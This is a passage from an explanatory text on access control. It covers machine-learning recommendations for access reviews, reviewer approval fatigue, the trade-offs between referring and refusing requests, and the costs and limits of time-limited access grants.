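A model can also recommend an answer and leave the decision to a person. Microsoft sells this for access reviews, in which managers periodically confirm who should keep their access. According to Microsoft's documentation, the system can recommend removing anyone who hasn't signed in for 30 days. This fixed rule will flag an employee on parental leave but miss a thief who uses a stolen account every day. Microsoft's announcement describes a separate machine learning model that uses the organization's reporting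 structure to estimate how closely a person is connected to the rest of the group. That model might well flag Alice, who now works in HR but is still in a sales group.

The protection depends on whether reviewers pay attention. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) report that reviewers revoke very little access, which they attribute to review tools that are hard to use. A manager with 300 permissions to confirm will probably approve nearly all of them. Recommendations can direct her attention to the doubtful ones, but if she accepts every recommendation without looking, the model is making the decisions under her name. AWS cites approval fatigue as a reason not to rely on human approval as the main control for AI agents.

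Sending only uncertain requests to a person reduces the work, but it can make a system look better than it is. On the policy that Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati wrote, one such system refused almost no legitimate requests outright but sent 76% of them to a person. The researchers therefore count refusals and referrals separately. Among systems that kept false permits to 2%, those that referred requests were the best choice only if a referral was less than about a fifth as bad as a refusal. A hospital might meet that condition during the day, when a supervisor answers in 30 seconds, but not at night.

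Referral is also useful for the hard-deny list. A clause can send a request to a person instead of refusing it, which is sensible when the company can't check the clause against a complete policy. The auditor who needs an invoice would then wait for an answer, and the person reviewing the request could notice that the clause is wrong.

### Granting access for a limited time

A temporary grant expires unless somebody renews it, which works well against surplus access. If Alice's permission for the sales invoices had expired every 90 days, she would have lost it within three months of moving to HR, even if nobody remembered to remove it.

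Expiry does much less against theft, because a thief can copy a payroll file in seconds, well within a one-hour grant. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati count both temporary access and access that is only monitored as full grants, so their fixed layer refuses both inside the hard-deny set. Short grants also require more decisions. An employee who needs a file every day makes one request a year under a yearly grant and about 250 under a daily one. If each decision had an independent 5% chance of a false denial, she would be locked out about 12 times a year under daily grants. The company could renew access automatically for people who keep using it, but then a thief who opened the file every day would keep his access too.
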